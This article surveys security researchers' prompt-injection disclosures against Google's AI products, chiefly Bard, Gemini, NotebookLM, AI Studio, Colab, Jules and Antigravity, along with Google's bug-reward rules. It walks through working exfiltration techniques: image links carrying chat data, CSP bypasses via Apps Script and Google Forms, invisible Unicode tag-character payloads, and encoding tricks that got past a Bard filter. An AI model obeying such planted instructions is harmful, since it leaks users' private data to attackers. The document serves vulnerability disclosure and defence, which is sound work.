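# Embrace The Red's prompt injection disclosures on Google Bard and Gemini

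## Prompt injection, image leaks and Google's bug reward program

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that writes text in reply to text. The attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as instructions. Since 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger has reported prompt injection flaws in Google's AI products, including the Gemini chatbot, originally called Bard, and has described them on the blog Embrace The Red.

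The blog also covers many products from other companies. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a paper that collects the blog's findings, lists eleven products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Discord and Google that leaked data in much the same way. In August 2025, Rehberger set out to publish one report a day on AI tools. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) called the series "fantastic and horrifying". Three of the first fifteen reports were about Google's coding agent Jules. The blog's posts usually show the attack working and say when the company received the report, when it replied and when it fixed the flaw, if it did.

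### Why a model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it reads

A chat product sends its model one long text, called the chat context, which contains everything the model takes into account when it writes its next reply. This includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the user's newest message and any email, web page or document the product has fetched. A developer can label fetched content as data, but the labels are also just text in the chat context. Training makes a model more likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee that it will.

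Rehberger compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up as part of a database command. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data, and Rehberger concludes that prompt injection currently has no deterministic fix, meaning one that is guaranteed by design to work every time. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Google's researchers similarly say they do not expect any single defence to solve the problem entirely.

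Recent tests support this, though unevenly. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes attacks on AI agents doing simulated office work. In legal tasks, the testers planted a fake directive from a law partner in a case note or stored document, and the agents treated it as genuine. In finance tasks, attacks that relied only on planted content succeeded 18% of the time, a rate 3.6 times lower than in the legal tasks. The paper attributes the difference to the finance attacks being in web pages, which agents are less likely to treat as authoritative than a law firm's internal notes, which are full of real instructions. The agents had no good way to check who had written either kind of document. Claude tended to ignore the planted instruction and finish the job, whereas GPT tended either to comply fully or to abandon the task.

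The security company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, and Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, gave it that name in September. The early cases were mostly direct, meaning that the person typing was the attacker and tried to get a model to ignore its developer's rules, as in what people now call a jailbreak. Kai Greshake and colleagues then described indirect prompt injection, in which someone else hides instructions, called the payload, in content that the model reads for a user. The user may only have asked for a summary of that content.

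Google's researchers built a test around that situation. An AI agent can read and send a user's email, and the earlier conversation contains a passport or social security number. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent emails the number to the attacker instead of summarising the message. Sending a user's private data to an attacker is called data exfiltration, and in this test it happens by email. Many of the products that Rehberger tested in 2023 could not send email, but they did display pictures.

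### How an image leak works

Chat models format their replies in Markdown, a light notation in which a few punctuation marks stand for a heading, a link or an image. An image in Markdown is a caption followed by a web address. The leak takes four steps:

1. The payload enters the chat context. It tells the model to write an image whose address lies on the attacker's server, and to put private data, such as a summary of the conversation, at the end of that address.
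2. The model writes the image link, encoding spaces and punctuation so that the data forms part of a valid address.
3. The chat page converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, and the link becomes an image element.
4. The user's browser requests the address at once, as it does for every picture on every page. The request carries the whole address, data included, and the attacker reads it in the server's log.

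The user's browser, not the model, connects to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image, and the data leaks even if no image exists at that address. This is called a zero-click leak because the user does not have to click anything. If the model writes an ordinary link instead, the leak is one-click, since the data is sent only when the user follows the link. Rehberger counts the image version among the most common security flaws in applications built on language models.

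A website can break the chain at the fourth step with a Content Security Policy (CSP), which lists the domains from which the browser may load images and other content. If the list allows images only from the company's own servers, the payload may still work on the model, and the model may still write the link, but the browser blocks the request and the data isn't sent. However, if an attacker can rent space on a listed domain and read its access logs, they can still get the data. Willison describes how this happened with ChatGPT, where OpenAI's own check on image addresses allowed a Microsoft domain on which anyone can set up storage. The 2023 Bard exploit bypassed Google's CSP in a similar way.

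The blunter remedy is to stop displaying external images altogether. The Hacker News (2025) reported that by June 2025 Google had done this in Gemini, with a filter that stops the chat page from rendering images hosted at external addresses. Related products can still be vulnerable, though. SC Media reported that the security firm Noma Labs had found a zero-click image leak in Gemini Enterprise, triggered when an employee's routine search brought up a poisoned email, calendar invitation or shared document.

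### The Vertex AI case

Vertex AI is Google Cloud's service for developers who build on Google's models, and Generative AI Studio was the part where they could try out prompts in a browser. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* describes an image leak in Generative AI Studio that used the basic mechanism almost unchanged. The payload instructed the model to print an image whose address ended in an encoded summary of the conversation, and not to put it in a code block, where it would have appeared as plain text. Rehberger also found that leaving the caption empty made the image very hard to notice, much like a single pixel. Screenshots show the reply on the page and the summary of the earlier chat on the receiving server.

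Rehberger reported the flaw on 30 August 2023. Google confirmed 22 minutes later that it was a security issue and would be fixed. It granted a reward on 16 September and, after Rehberger asked, confirmed on 19 October that a fix was in place. Rehberger suspected the fix had been made some weeks earlier, perhaps around the date of the reward. As far as Rehberger could tell, Generative AI Studio had stopped turning links and images into HTML. This prevents leaks through links, which need one click, as well as through images, which need none. Rehberger thought it was probably the best possible fix for a tool that needed neither feature.

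Although the demonstration proved that data could be leaked, Rehberger rated the flaw only medium severity. Generative AI Studio had no integrations yet that could pull outside content into the prompt, so an attacker could not deliver a payload remotely. The victim would have had to paste the attacker's text into the prompt, as people do when they want a text analysed, or possibly fine-tune a model (train it further) on data the attacker had tampered with.

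Google classified the report as an abuse-related methodology with high impact but low likelihood, and Rehberger agreed that this made sense.

### How Google rates such reports

The wording of that verdict comes from Google's Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP), through which the company has received, rated and paid for outside security reports since 2010. One branch, the Abuse VRP, covers abuse risks. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe a vulnerability as a loophole that needs a fix, and an abuse risk as often inherent in a useful feature, which should stay on but needs safeguards. Prompt injection has elements of both. A model that follows instructions in text is doing what people want, but a page that loads images from any server has a loophole, which Google could close completely in Vertex AI.

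For abuse reports Google sets the reward by two judgements, impact and probability:

| Probability | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | credit only |

These amounts were current in March 2025, but the scale predates the Vertex AI report. SecurityWeek (2020) reported the same maximum when Google raised it from $5,000 in September 2020. A high-impact, low-probability finding would therefore earn $1,337, a tenth of the maximum, although the reward panel may depart from the table. Rehberger's post gives the date of the reward but not the amount.

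Impact covers the potential for privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, and the number of users at risk. For VRP reports in general, the panel starts from the most dangerous attack scenario it can think of, according to Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*. This helps explain why a demonstration on a harmless test conversation can still count as high impact, since a developer's real conversation might contain anything.

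Probability covers what an attacker needs beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and how likely the victim is to notice. In Vertex AI, the near-invisible image made the attack hard to notice, but the victim had to paste in the payload, and this major prerequisite evidently outweighed the stealth. Such a rating can become outdated even if the flaw itself doesn't change. If Google had let Generative AI Studio read a user's email while the page still loaded outside images, the victim would no longer have needed to paste in the payload. Bard did have access to such content when Rehberger attacked it later in 2023. Google applied the same two criteria when it rated the report on false memories in Gemini.

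Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) gives some evidence of how often attackers try this. The company's threat researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for known patterns of indirect prompt injection. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a small number of attempts at data theft, mostly crude. They saw no significant use of the exfiltration techniques that researchers had published in 2025, but malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These findings give some support to low probability ratings, but only for the open web. The archive holds few social media posts, and a crawler cannot reach private email or shared documents, where a targeted payload would more likely be.

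### What Google's AI rules accept now

On 26 October 2023, a week after confirming the Vertex AI fix, Google (2023) published its first criteria for reports on AI products. Google accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the state of the victim's account or assets, and injections into tools whose output fed decisions directly affecting users. It excluded jailbreaks and false statements that users produced in their own sessions, and issues it already knew about. An image leak fits these criteria poorly because it copies data out without changing the account. A researcher could still submit one under a general clause for any bug that clearly met the program's usual standard.

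On 6 October 2025, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a separate Google AI VRP in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. The new program took over the AI issues that the Abuse VRP had handled and put abuse and security flaws under one set of rules. Google had by then paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports. The accepted categories now include leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval, changes to a victim's account or data, and lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Rewards depend on both the harm and the product. Google counts Gemini, Search and the core Workspace applications as flagship products, and AI Studio and Jules as standard ones. An attack that changes a victim's account or data can earn up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one, while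 a leak of sensitive data can earn up to $15,000 in either. Bonuses for outstanding reports can raise a payment to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

Google's reward program covers indirect prompt injection that causes a security harm, although some press accounts, including SecurityWeek's, misleadingly say that it excludes prompt injection as such. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* relays two of Google's examples: an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster that Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo presented at the DEF CON security conference in 2026, also lists data exfiltration and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection as part of the program's scope. The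 program excludes content problems, where the model produces something false, offensive or against policy. Google asks users to report those through the feedback button in the product, which records the model version and context that its safety teams need.

An injection that only misleads the reader is harder to classify under the reward program. On 22 June 2023, two months before the Vertex AI report, Rehberger told Google that instructions hidden in a Google Docs file could make its AI features display a scam message with a phone number to call. The attack doesn't leak data or alter accounts. Rehberger still listed it as unresolved in December 2024, and none of the categories announced in 2025 clearly covers it. The closest category, phishing, requires HTML code that persists on a Google site and reaches other users without a warning that the content came from a user.

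The AI VRP has stayed open while Google has cut back elsewhere. On 1 October 2026, the company stopped accepting most reports to its separate program for open-source software until 2027, blaming a surge of automated submissions, most of them invalid. For open-source projects closely linked to its AI products, Google directs reports of flaws to the AI VRP instead (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

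## The 2023 Bard exploit: chat history leaked through a Google Doc

On 19 September 2023, Google launched Bard Extensions, which let Bard fetch information from a user's Gmail, Docs and Drive, and from Maps, YouTube, and flight and hotel search. Bard could use several of these in one conversation. In *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*, Pinsky (2023) suggested asking Bard to find a résumé in Drive and turn it into a short personal statement. Google said it would not show content from Gmail, Docs and Drive to human reviewers, or use it to show ads or train Bard. Users could also switch Extensions off. These assurances covered what Google would do with the data, but not text that other people could put into a user's account, which Bard would now read alongside the user's own.

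In July 2023, soon after Bard gained the ability to analyse pictures, *Image to Prompt Injection with Google Bard* showed Bard following instructions written in a picture that Rehberger had asked it to describe. Once Extensions were out, Rehberger asked Bard to summarise some older YouTube videos that contained instructions, and Bard followed those too. A test with Google Docs also worked.

Google Docs gave attackers a much better way to deliver a payload than images did. An image reaches Bard only if the user uploads it, but anyone can share a Google Doc with another user without asking first. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Google Bard* calls this force-sharing, and email has the same weakness. The payload can then stay in the victim's account until the victim asks Bard a question that retrieves it. Once the victim had asked, the leak was zero-click.

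Rehberger worked on the attack with Kai Greshake, who had helped describe indirect prompt injection, and Joseph Thacker, who won Google's 2023 bug-hunting event for language model products. Singh reports in *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration* that the three had it working less than 24 hours after Extensions launched. Willison called it the first reported prompt injection attack on Bard's access to personal documents in *Hacking Google Bard*. Willison also thought such attacks were inevitable wherever a system combines private data with untrusted input.

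### Getting past the Content Security Policy

Bard turned Markdown images into HTML, so the usual method of leaking data through image addresses looked possible. Rehberger quickly developed a payload that made Bard read back the conversation and put it into an image address. But the Content Security Policy (CSP) stopped the browser from loading images from an outside server, so no data leaked.

*We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024) reproduces the full policy, which allowed images from bard.datacommons.org and from every subdomain of seven Google domains, including google.com, googleusercontent.com and youtube.com. Such a broad rule is safe only if outsiders cannot receive data at any of those subdomains, but Google Apps Script lets them do so. A customer writes a small program, much like an Office macro, and Google runs it at an address under script.google.com. The browser treats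 a request to that address like any other request to Google.

Rehberger wrote a script called the Bard Logger. Whenever a browser requested the script's URL, the script copied the data attached to the URL into a Google Doc that Rehberger could read. The request had to come from the victim's browser, so the script had to accept requests from strangers. Google at first seemed not to allow this, but Rehberger found a setting that removed the need to sign in.

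The attacker now needed no server outside Google. The payload was in one Google Doc, the stolen text arrived in another, and a Google service connected the two. A company monitoring its network for traffic to unfamiliar sites would have seen only traffic to Google.

### Why the payload needed examples

The payload was written as a notice from a legal department to everyone reading the document. Its instructions were for Bard to print only the specified text and, as in the Vertex AI attack, to avoid a code block. Bard was also instructed to take the first 20 words of the conversation, check that it had started from the beginning, and insert the words into an image URL, replacing spaces with plus signs.

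Four examples followed, each pairing a short phrase, such as a greeting, with the image link that Bard should produce from it. Embrace the Red describes this as in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. The other chatbots Rehberger had attacked did not need examples.

*Anatomy of a Hack*, Second Thoughts' walkthrough of the exploit, written with feedback from Rehberger, offers a plausible reason for this insistence. An image link looks nothing like ordinary prose, and Bard had to produce every part in the right order without stray spaces or punctuation. If Bard garbled the link, the browser might never send the request. The examples also put the copied words in a slightly different part of the address than the main instruction did. This probably didn't matter, because the logger recorded everything attached to the address.

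Rehberger says in a postscript to the payload that it took ten tries to get right. He evidently had to find the wording by trial and error, but that is not much of an obstacle, because an attacker could make all ten attempts in a private account before sharing the document.

### One sentence's path to the log

Suppose a user opens a chat with a sentence from Second Thoughts' example, "We're making an offer to acquire Acme Widgets." Bard answers, and the exchange stays in the chat context. The user then asks Bard about a guide to pricing acquisitions, which the attacker wrote and shared. Bard fetches the guide through the Extension, which puts the payload into the same context as the sentence about Acme.

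Bard follows the payload's instructions and copies the sentence from the start of the conversation, with plus signs between the words, into an image address that points to the attacker's script. The chat page turns this into an image element. The address is on google.com, which the CSP allows, so the user's browser sends the request. Google runs the script, and the sentence about Acme Widgets appears in the attacker's document, along with the next dozen words of the chat.

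Rehberger did not try to hide the attack in his demonstration. The payload also had Bard print a success message and a thank-you, which a real attacker would leave out. The 20-word limit was arbitrary, and Second Thoughts points out that an attacker could instead ask for a summary of the most sensitive parts of the conversation.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classes the case as an exercise, meaning researchers carried it out and no known victim lost data. PromptRiskDB's *Google Bard Conversation Exfiltration* reproduces the entry, which divides the attack into seven steps, including three preparatory ones such as writing the payload and setting up the script. The entry lists the harms as loss of privacy and the possibility that an attacker would use the stolen conversation to target the victim again.

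### A second team leaked email

Roni Carta and Justin Gardner found the same flaw independently. Thacker messaged them about Extensions 20 minutes after Google's announcement, and they targeted email. Their prompt had Bard copy the latest message in the user's inbox into an image address.

They also found another way past the CSP. Google Cloud gives its customers' servers addresses under googleusercontent.com, which the CSP allowed, so Gardner set up a server there to receive the data. But Bard now refused to help whenever the prompt contained that domain, and Carta concluded that a filter was blocking it. The pair got around the filter by sending the request through a redirect on google.com and encoding some of the letters in the blocked domain's name.

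Carta published a prompt that the researchers typed into Bard themselves, whereas Rehberger's payload arrived in a document. Carta acknowledges that Rehberger's exploit went a little further. Together, the two demonstrations suggest that a shared document could have leaked a victim's email as well as the chat, although neither write-up shows this.

Google paid Carta and Gardner $20,000 for their bug, plus $1,337 for ranking third among the "coolest bugs" at the event where they submitted it. The $20,000 was well above the $13,337 maximum in Google's table for abuse reports. That payment is only a rough guide to how Google rated Rehberger's report, because the event was by invitation and Embrace the Red's post mentions neither a severity rating nor a reward.

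### What Google changed

Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September 2023, the day Extensions launched. On 19 October, he asked Google about its status, hoping to show the exploit at Ekoparty, a security conference in Argentina. Google confirmed the fix and agreed to the demonstration. Embrace The Red published the details in early November. The post does not give the date of the fix, so Bard could have been exposed for up to 30 days.

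Other companies had the same problem. *New Important Instructions*, a December slide deck (Rehberger, 2023), lists seven products with data leaks through images and their status as of November. Six, including Bard, had fixes, while OpenAI had declined to fix ChatGPT.

The details of the Bard fix were less clear. Rehberger saw that the CSP had not changed and that Bard still displayed images, so he inferred that Google was now filtering out attempts to insert data into an image address. Second Thoughts says only that Google made a change to stop the precise technique Rehberger had described. Willison wanted to know how the fix worked and how well it would withstand variations of the attack.

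The question was reasonable because a filter on the data is harder to get right than a CSP check. With CSP, the browser only checks where a request is going. A filter has to recognise private text inside an address, and an attacker can encode the text differently, shorten it or spread it over several images. Ordinary image addresses also contain long strings of meaningless characters, so a strict filter would block harmless pictures. Carta and Gardner had already defeated one filter in Bard by changing how a few letters were written. That filter looked for a domain name, so their success doesn't prove that the later one was just as weak, but it shows how easily this kind of check can fail.

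Google had stronger options. It appeared to have stopped displaying images and links entirely in Vertex AI's Generative AI Studio. Doing the same in Bard would have been a bigger loss, because pictures from Google Search were part of the product. Google could also have removed script.google.com from the addresses that Bard's CSP allowed. That would have blocked the Bard Logger no matter how the payload disguised the data, but Carta and Gardner's server would still have worked.

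By 2025, Google had gone further in Bard's successor, Gemini, which no longer displayed external images. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says that Gemini also removes links that look suspicious, using the company's Safe Browsing service to identify them. *The Trifecta*, an account of three Gemini flaws by the security company Tenable, says that Gemini filtered or restricted images, sent links through a google.com address and cut suspicious replies short. Tenable's researchers therefore looked for a way to leak data through one of Gemini's tools.

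### The same weakness in Superhuman

Two years after the Bard fix, trusting a Google domain also created a vulnerability in Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant. Its CSP allowed images from docs.google.com. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published by the security company PromptArmor in January 2026, describes how an attacker could use this to steal a user's mail.

The attacker sends the victim an email that contains a payload. The victim doesn't have to open it. When the victim asks the assistant to summarise recent mail, the assistant reads the payload along with the other messages. PromptArmor hid the payload in white text on a white background, but says the attack would also work with visible text.

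PromptArmor logged the stolen emails with Google Forms, a survey tool that runs on docs.google.com. A form's owner can create a link that already contains an answer, and opening the link submits it. The payload was an instruction to put the emails into such a link and display it as an image, on the pretext that the user must have the chance to give feedback on the search results. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form, and the attacker could read the emails among the responses. One reply leaked parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor also obtained the full text of several messages at once, including financial, legal and medical information.

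Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, identified Superhuman's CSP rule as the root cause. The rule allowed only one subdomain of google.com, whereas Bard's allowed all of them, yet the attack on Superhuman needed no custom program. A shorter list of allowed sites is therefore not enough if a site on it stores data that strangers send to it. Whoever writes the list has to know every feature of every site on it, and those features can change.

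PromptArmor reported the flaw on Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and released a first patch the next day. PromptArmor had also found a leak that the CSP could not have prevented. Superhuman's assistant could open any web address to look things up, so a payload could make it open an address on the attacker's site that contained private data.

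The Google Forms route later worked against OpenAI's agent Codex. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes how a malicious email made Codex leak other emails through an image link and a form. PromptArmor reported the flaw in April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time the details came out in May.

Willison records other ways that lists of trusted domains have failed. Salesforce's CSP still allowed a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data from the company's AI agent. Anthropic's Claude Cowork limited its agent to approved domains, including Anthropic's service for developers. PromptArmor's payload included the attacker's access key for that service, and the agent used it to upload the victim's files to the attacker's account.

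## Similar leaks in NotebookLM, AI Studio, Colab and Google's coding tools

Attackers could only get data out of Bard through a Google domain, because the CSP blocked images from anywhere else. In NotebookLM, AI Studio and Colab, Rehberger's payloads sent data straight to an outside server.

### NotebookLM

NotebookLM answers questions about documents that users upload. Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* describes an attacker who controls only one field in such a document. For example, a customer could write a payload in the description field of their own profile, and a company employee could later upload the customer list to NotebookLM. The title refers to a cartoon about SQL injection, in which a boy's name contains a command that deletes his school's records.

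In the demonstration, the payload was in the record of a customer named Sarah. It instructed NotebookLM to add the email address and code of Johann, the customer in the row above, to an image URL. When the user asked to see all the customers, the reply included a line of text that the payload had inserted. When the user asked to see Sarah's record, NotebookLM displayed the image, which sent Johann's details to Rehberger's server.

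Rehberger then uploaded a second document containing internal sales information. A payload in the customer list made NotebookLM leak the United States and Germany sales figures from that document. An attacker could therefore leak data from documents they could not edit, and Rehberger rated the flaw high severity. A payload could also make NotebookLM invent rows or omit real ones, which could ruin the user's analysis without leaking any data.

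Both payloads specified which data to leak. A real attacker would have to guess what else the user had uploaded, or write a more general instruction. By April 2024, the attack still worked but was less reliable.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 4 December 2023. Google confirmed it but still had not fixed it 132 days after the report, when Rehberger published the details, citing an industry norm of three to four months. The Google Labs product team then contacted Rehberger directly. Willison's *Google NotebookLM Data Exfiltration* dates the fix to 18 April 2024, and Rehberger noted it on the blog the next day. The fix came within a few days of publication, which suggests that the delay had more to do with priorities or internal communication than with technical difficulty.

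Rehberger had advised Google to stop displaying images and clickable links that pointed to arbitrary domains. The update to the post confirms only that the image leak was gone.

### AI Studio

Developers use AI Studio to try out Google's Gemini models. Rehberger had already described one leak there, in a post the blog lists as *Google AI Studio - Mass Data Exfiltration*, when users could still upload entire folders. By August 2024 Google had removed folder uploads, but users could upload a zip archive of many files instead, and Rehberger found that images could leak data again. Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* calls this an apparent regression (the return of an old bug) or a bypass of the earlier fix.

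When Rehberger retested AI Studio, Markdown images worked only occasionally. Asking the model to write the HTML image element directly worked much better and made the payload simpler. Rehberger thought this might always have worked, since AI Studio had no CSP.

In the demonstration, a user uploads a batch of employee performance reviews for analysis, unaware that one file contains a payload. For every file in the chat, the model then writes an image element whose address contains the file's name and a 60-word summary of its contents. The browser requests each image separately, so the attacker receives summaries of all the other employees' reviews. Rehberger made the images transparent and one pixel in size so the user wouldn't notice them.

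This payload was more practical than the ones for NotebookLM because it worked without the files' names or a description of their contents. Splitting the data across many requests also allowed it to leak more than would fit in a single image address. In another demonstration, the payload was text in the frames of a video, and asking AI Studio to analyse the video triggered the leak.

Rehberger could not get a date for a fix through Google's official security channel, so he tagged Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product lead, in a public message on X. Kilpatrick replied on 7 August 2024 that he was working on it. On the same day, Willison (2024), in *Google AI Studio data exfiltration demo*, described the flaw as yet another case of a classic vulnerability. Within 24 hours of Rehberger's message, AI Studio was showing image elements as text instead of rendering them as pictures.

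As with NotebookLM, the fix came soon after the product team and the public heard about the flaw. Google may already have been working on one or both fixes, but it had not given Rehberger a date for either through the official channel.

### Colab

Google Colab lets people write and run code in notebooks, documents that combine code, text and results. In November 2023, Rehberger tried Colab's new AI assistant and extracted the system prompt, in which Google pleaded with the model not to render images. If Google meant this to prevent leaks, it needed a defence outside the prompt, because system instructions are "more like suggestions", as Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024) puts it.

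Rehberger soon got past the instruction. He put the image link in the payload in fragments and had the model join them, a trick he also used in NotebookLM. The resulting image leaked the user's previous message to his server.

The victim still had to paste in the payload, so Rehberger considered the flaw low severity. He reported it immediately, on 29 November 2023, because he expected Google to start including the notebook's contents in the prompt. Anyone who could get a victim to open a notebook could then deliver a payload, and he told Google this would raise the severity to high.

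Google confirmed and fixed the flaw and closed the ticket in January 2024, but paid no reward. It had paid for the Vertex AI report three months earlier, even though that attack also required the victim to paste in the payload. Rehberger reported the NotebookLM flaw five days after the Colab one and rated it much more serious, yet it stayed open about three months longer. He said Google had triaged, fixed and rewarded similar findings differently, and took this as a sign that the industry had not yet worked out what counted as safe behaviour for such products.

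In 2024 Colab began to put notebook content in the prompt. This did not open a zero-click leak, because Google had already fixed the image flaw. Clickable links were still a problem. Colab sent them through a Google address that showed a confirmation page before the user left, but it exempted links to Google's own domains.

Rehberger exploited this exception with Apps Script, as in the Bard attack. Instructions in a notebook made the assistant talk like a pirate, ask for the user's name and email address, and offer a link labelled "I'm feeling lucky". The link's address contained the user's answers and the notebook's source code. Clicking it sent both to Rehberger's log, with no confirmation page. The code's output was safe only because Colab did not include it in the prompt. A link to a Google Meet call also opened without a warning, so a scammer could use one to bring a victim into a live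 conversation.

### Invisible instructions in Jules and Gemini

Jules, Google's coding agent, can take on tasks from GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss problems in posts called issues. On a public project, a stranger may write the issue. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes an issue that seemed to ask only for a comment in the program's main function but also contained text in Unicode tag characters. These characters stand for ordinary letters and symbols and don't appear on the screen, but the model can still read them. People often call this technique ASCII smuggling.

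The invisible text contained instructions for Jules to add another function, then compile and run the program. Jules made a plan, which was approved automatically, and carried out every step. A user could also assign an issue to Jules by adding a label on GitHub, and Jules then copied the issue's text, including the hidden characters. These were invisible in Jules too, but the extra steps appeared in the details of its plan, so a careful user had some chance of catching the attack. The model didn't always follow invisible instructions.

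Rehberger had reported the root cause, that Gemini models follow instructions hidden in such characters, on 22 February 2024. Google accepted the report as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. Models at the time were not very good at reading the hidden text, but Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, frequently followed it. Rehberger reported the Jules case on 26 May 2025 and published it in August, when Jules had left beta testing and there was still no sign of a fix.

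Google took a different view of a similar report from the security company FireTail. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by FireTail researcher vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation whose title looks like an ordinary meeting to the user but contains hidden characters that Gemini also reads. The hidden text can change what Gemini tells the user about the event, including who organised it. FireTail reported the problem on 18 September 2025 and received a "no action" reply, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reason, that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works by deceiving a person.

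That fairly describes a false meeting organiser, but not the Jules demonstration, where the agent ran the attacker's code itself. It is also hard to reconcile with Google's 2024 decision to accept the same root cause as a bug.

Removing tag characters before they reach the model would stop attackers from hiding instructions this way, though prompt injection with visible text would still work. It is also much easier than teaching a model to recognise malicious instructions. Tag characters have few legitimate uses, mostly in emoji, so software can look for long runs of them. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude were safe from the attack, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were not. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* attributes the difference to the safe products cleaning their input.

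However, a product can be safe in one form and vulnerable in another. In February 2026, Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* showed hidden instructions working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, despite FireTail's result for Claude. By 10 February, Claude Code was detecting and refusing them. The same post still listed Gemini among the models known to follow invisible text, and said that all the major model makers had received several reports of the problem over the previous two years. Rehberger had promised to update the Jules post if he learned more from Google, and that post records no fix.

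### Antigravity and the "known issues" list

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with built-in AI agents, on 18 November 2025. It drew on Windsurf, an existing editor whose code Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and wanted to know whether Antigravity had inherited them. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five:

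1. By default, the model decided which terminal commands were safe to run without asking the user. Instructions in a source file made it download a script and run it. Models often refused such requests, but Rehberger found ways to get both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to comply.
2. Antigravity passed invisible tag characters to Gemini, so a developer could review a file and miss the payload.
3. The agent could use any tool on a connected MCP server without approval. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to link models to outside services. In one test, the payload arrived in a ticket from a project tracker.
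4. The agent could read a file of passwords and keys, then send its contents to an attacker with a tool meant for reading web pages.
5. When Rehberger asked Antigravity to explain a source file containing a payload, it leaked the same kind of file through an image.

Rehberger withheld the payloads and said the problems were relatively simple to fix. Google instead began listing them publicly as "known issues". Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) reproduces the two entries, one for data exfiltration through indirect prompt injection and the other for code execution when the agent is allowed to run commands automatically. Google still wanted reports of attacks that ran code with automatic command execution switched off.

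Willison (2025) reports in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that known issues did not qualify for rewards, though Google was working on fixes. He also relays that Google had classed an image leak reported by another researcher, P1njc70r, as intended behaviour. Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025) reported that Antigravity's terms of use warned of "certain security limitations", including data exfiltration and unauthorised code execution.

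Mindgard, a security company, reported on 19 November that a malicious project could install a lasting backdoor. Google closed the report two days later as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and pointed to its list of known issues. Mindgard objected that the attack worked with automatic commands off, which Google had asked to hear about, and Google reopened the report that day. On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the list's data exfiltration entry from Markdown alone to include tool calls and other means, so it now covered the fourth of Rehberger's flaws as well as the fifth. Later that day, after Mindgard had published its findings, Google said it had sent the report to the product team.

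PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a payload in tiny print on a web page that made Antigravity's agent collect cloud credentials and open a URL containing them. Antigravity's browser was supposed to visit only approved domains, but the default list included a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests. PromptArmor skipped private disclosure because Google had said it already knew about the risk.

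The case for publishing known issues is that a list warns users and spares Google from handling the same report many times. Prompt injection also has no complete fix, as Gavish (2026) acknowledges for Google in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. But a code editor can still block outside images. SC Media reported that by November 2025 Google had resolved the image leak Noma Labs found in Gemini Enterprise. That same month, Google launched Antigravity with a similar leak.

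Google did fix some Antigravity flaws in 2026. Pillar Security reported on 6 January that a prompt injection could run code even in the product's Secure Mode. Google patched the flaw on 28 February and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop. The attack defeated the setting a cautious user would have chosen, so it fell outside the risks Google had asked users to accept.

There are also signs that Google has added some of the missing approval steps. In the forum question *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, a user complains that Antigravity asks for permission every time the agent calls an MCP tool. This is only one user's experience, but Rehberger had found that control missing. Version 2.1.1, released on 22 June 2026, made the agent ask before opening certain sensitive folders in strict mode, according to a forum reply to Erick_Joseph in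 *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*.

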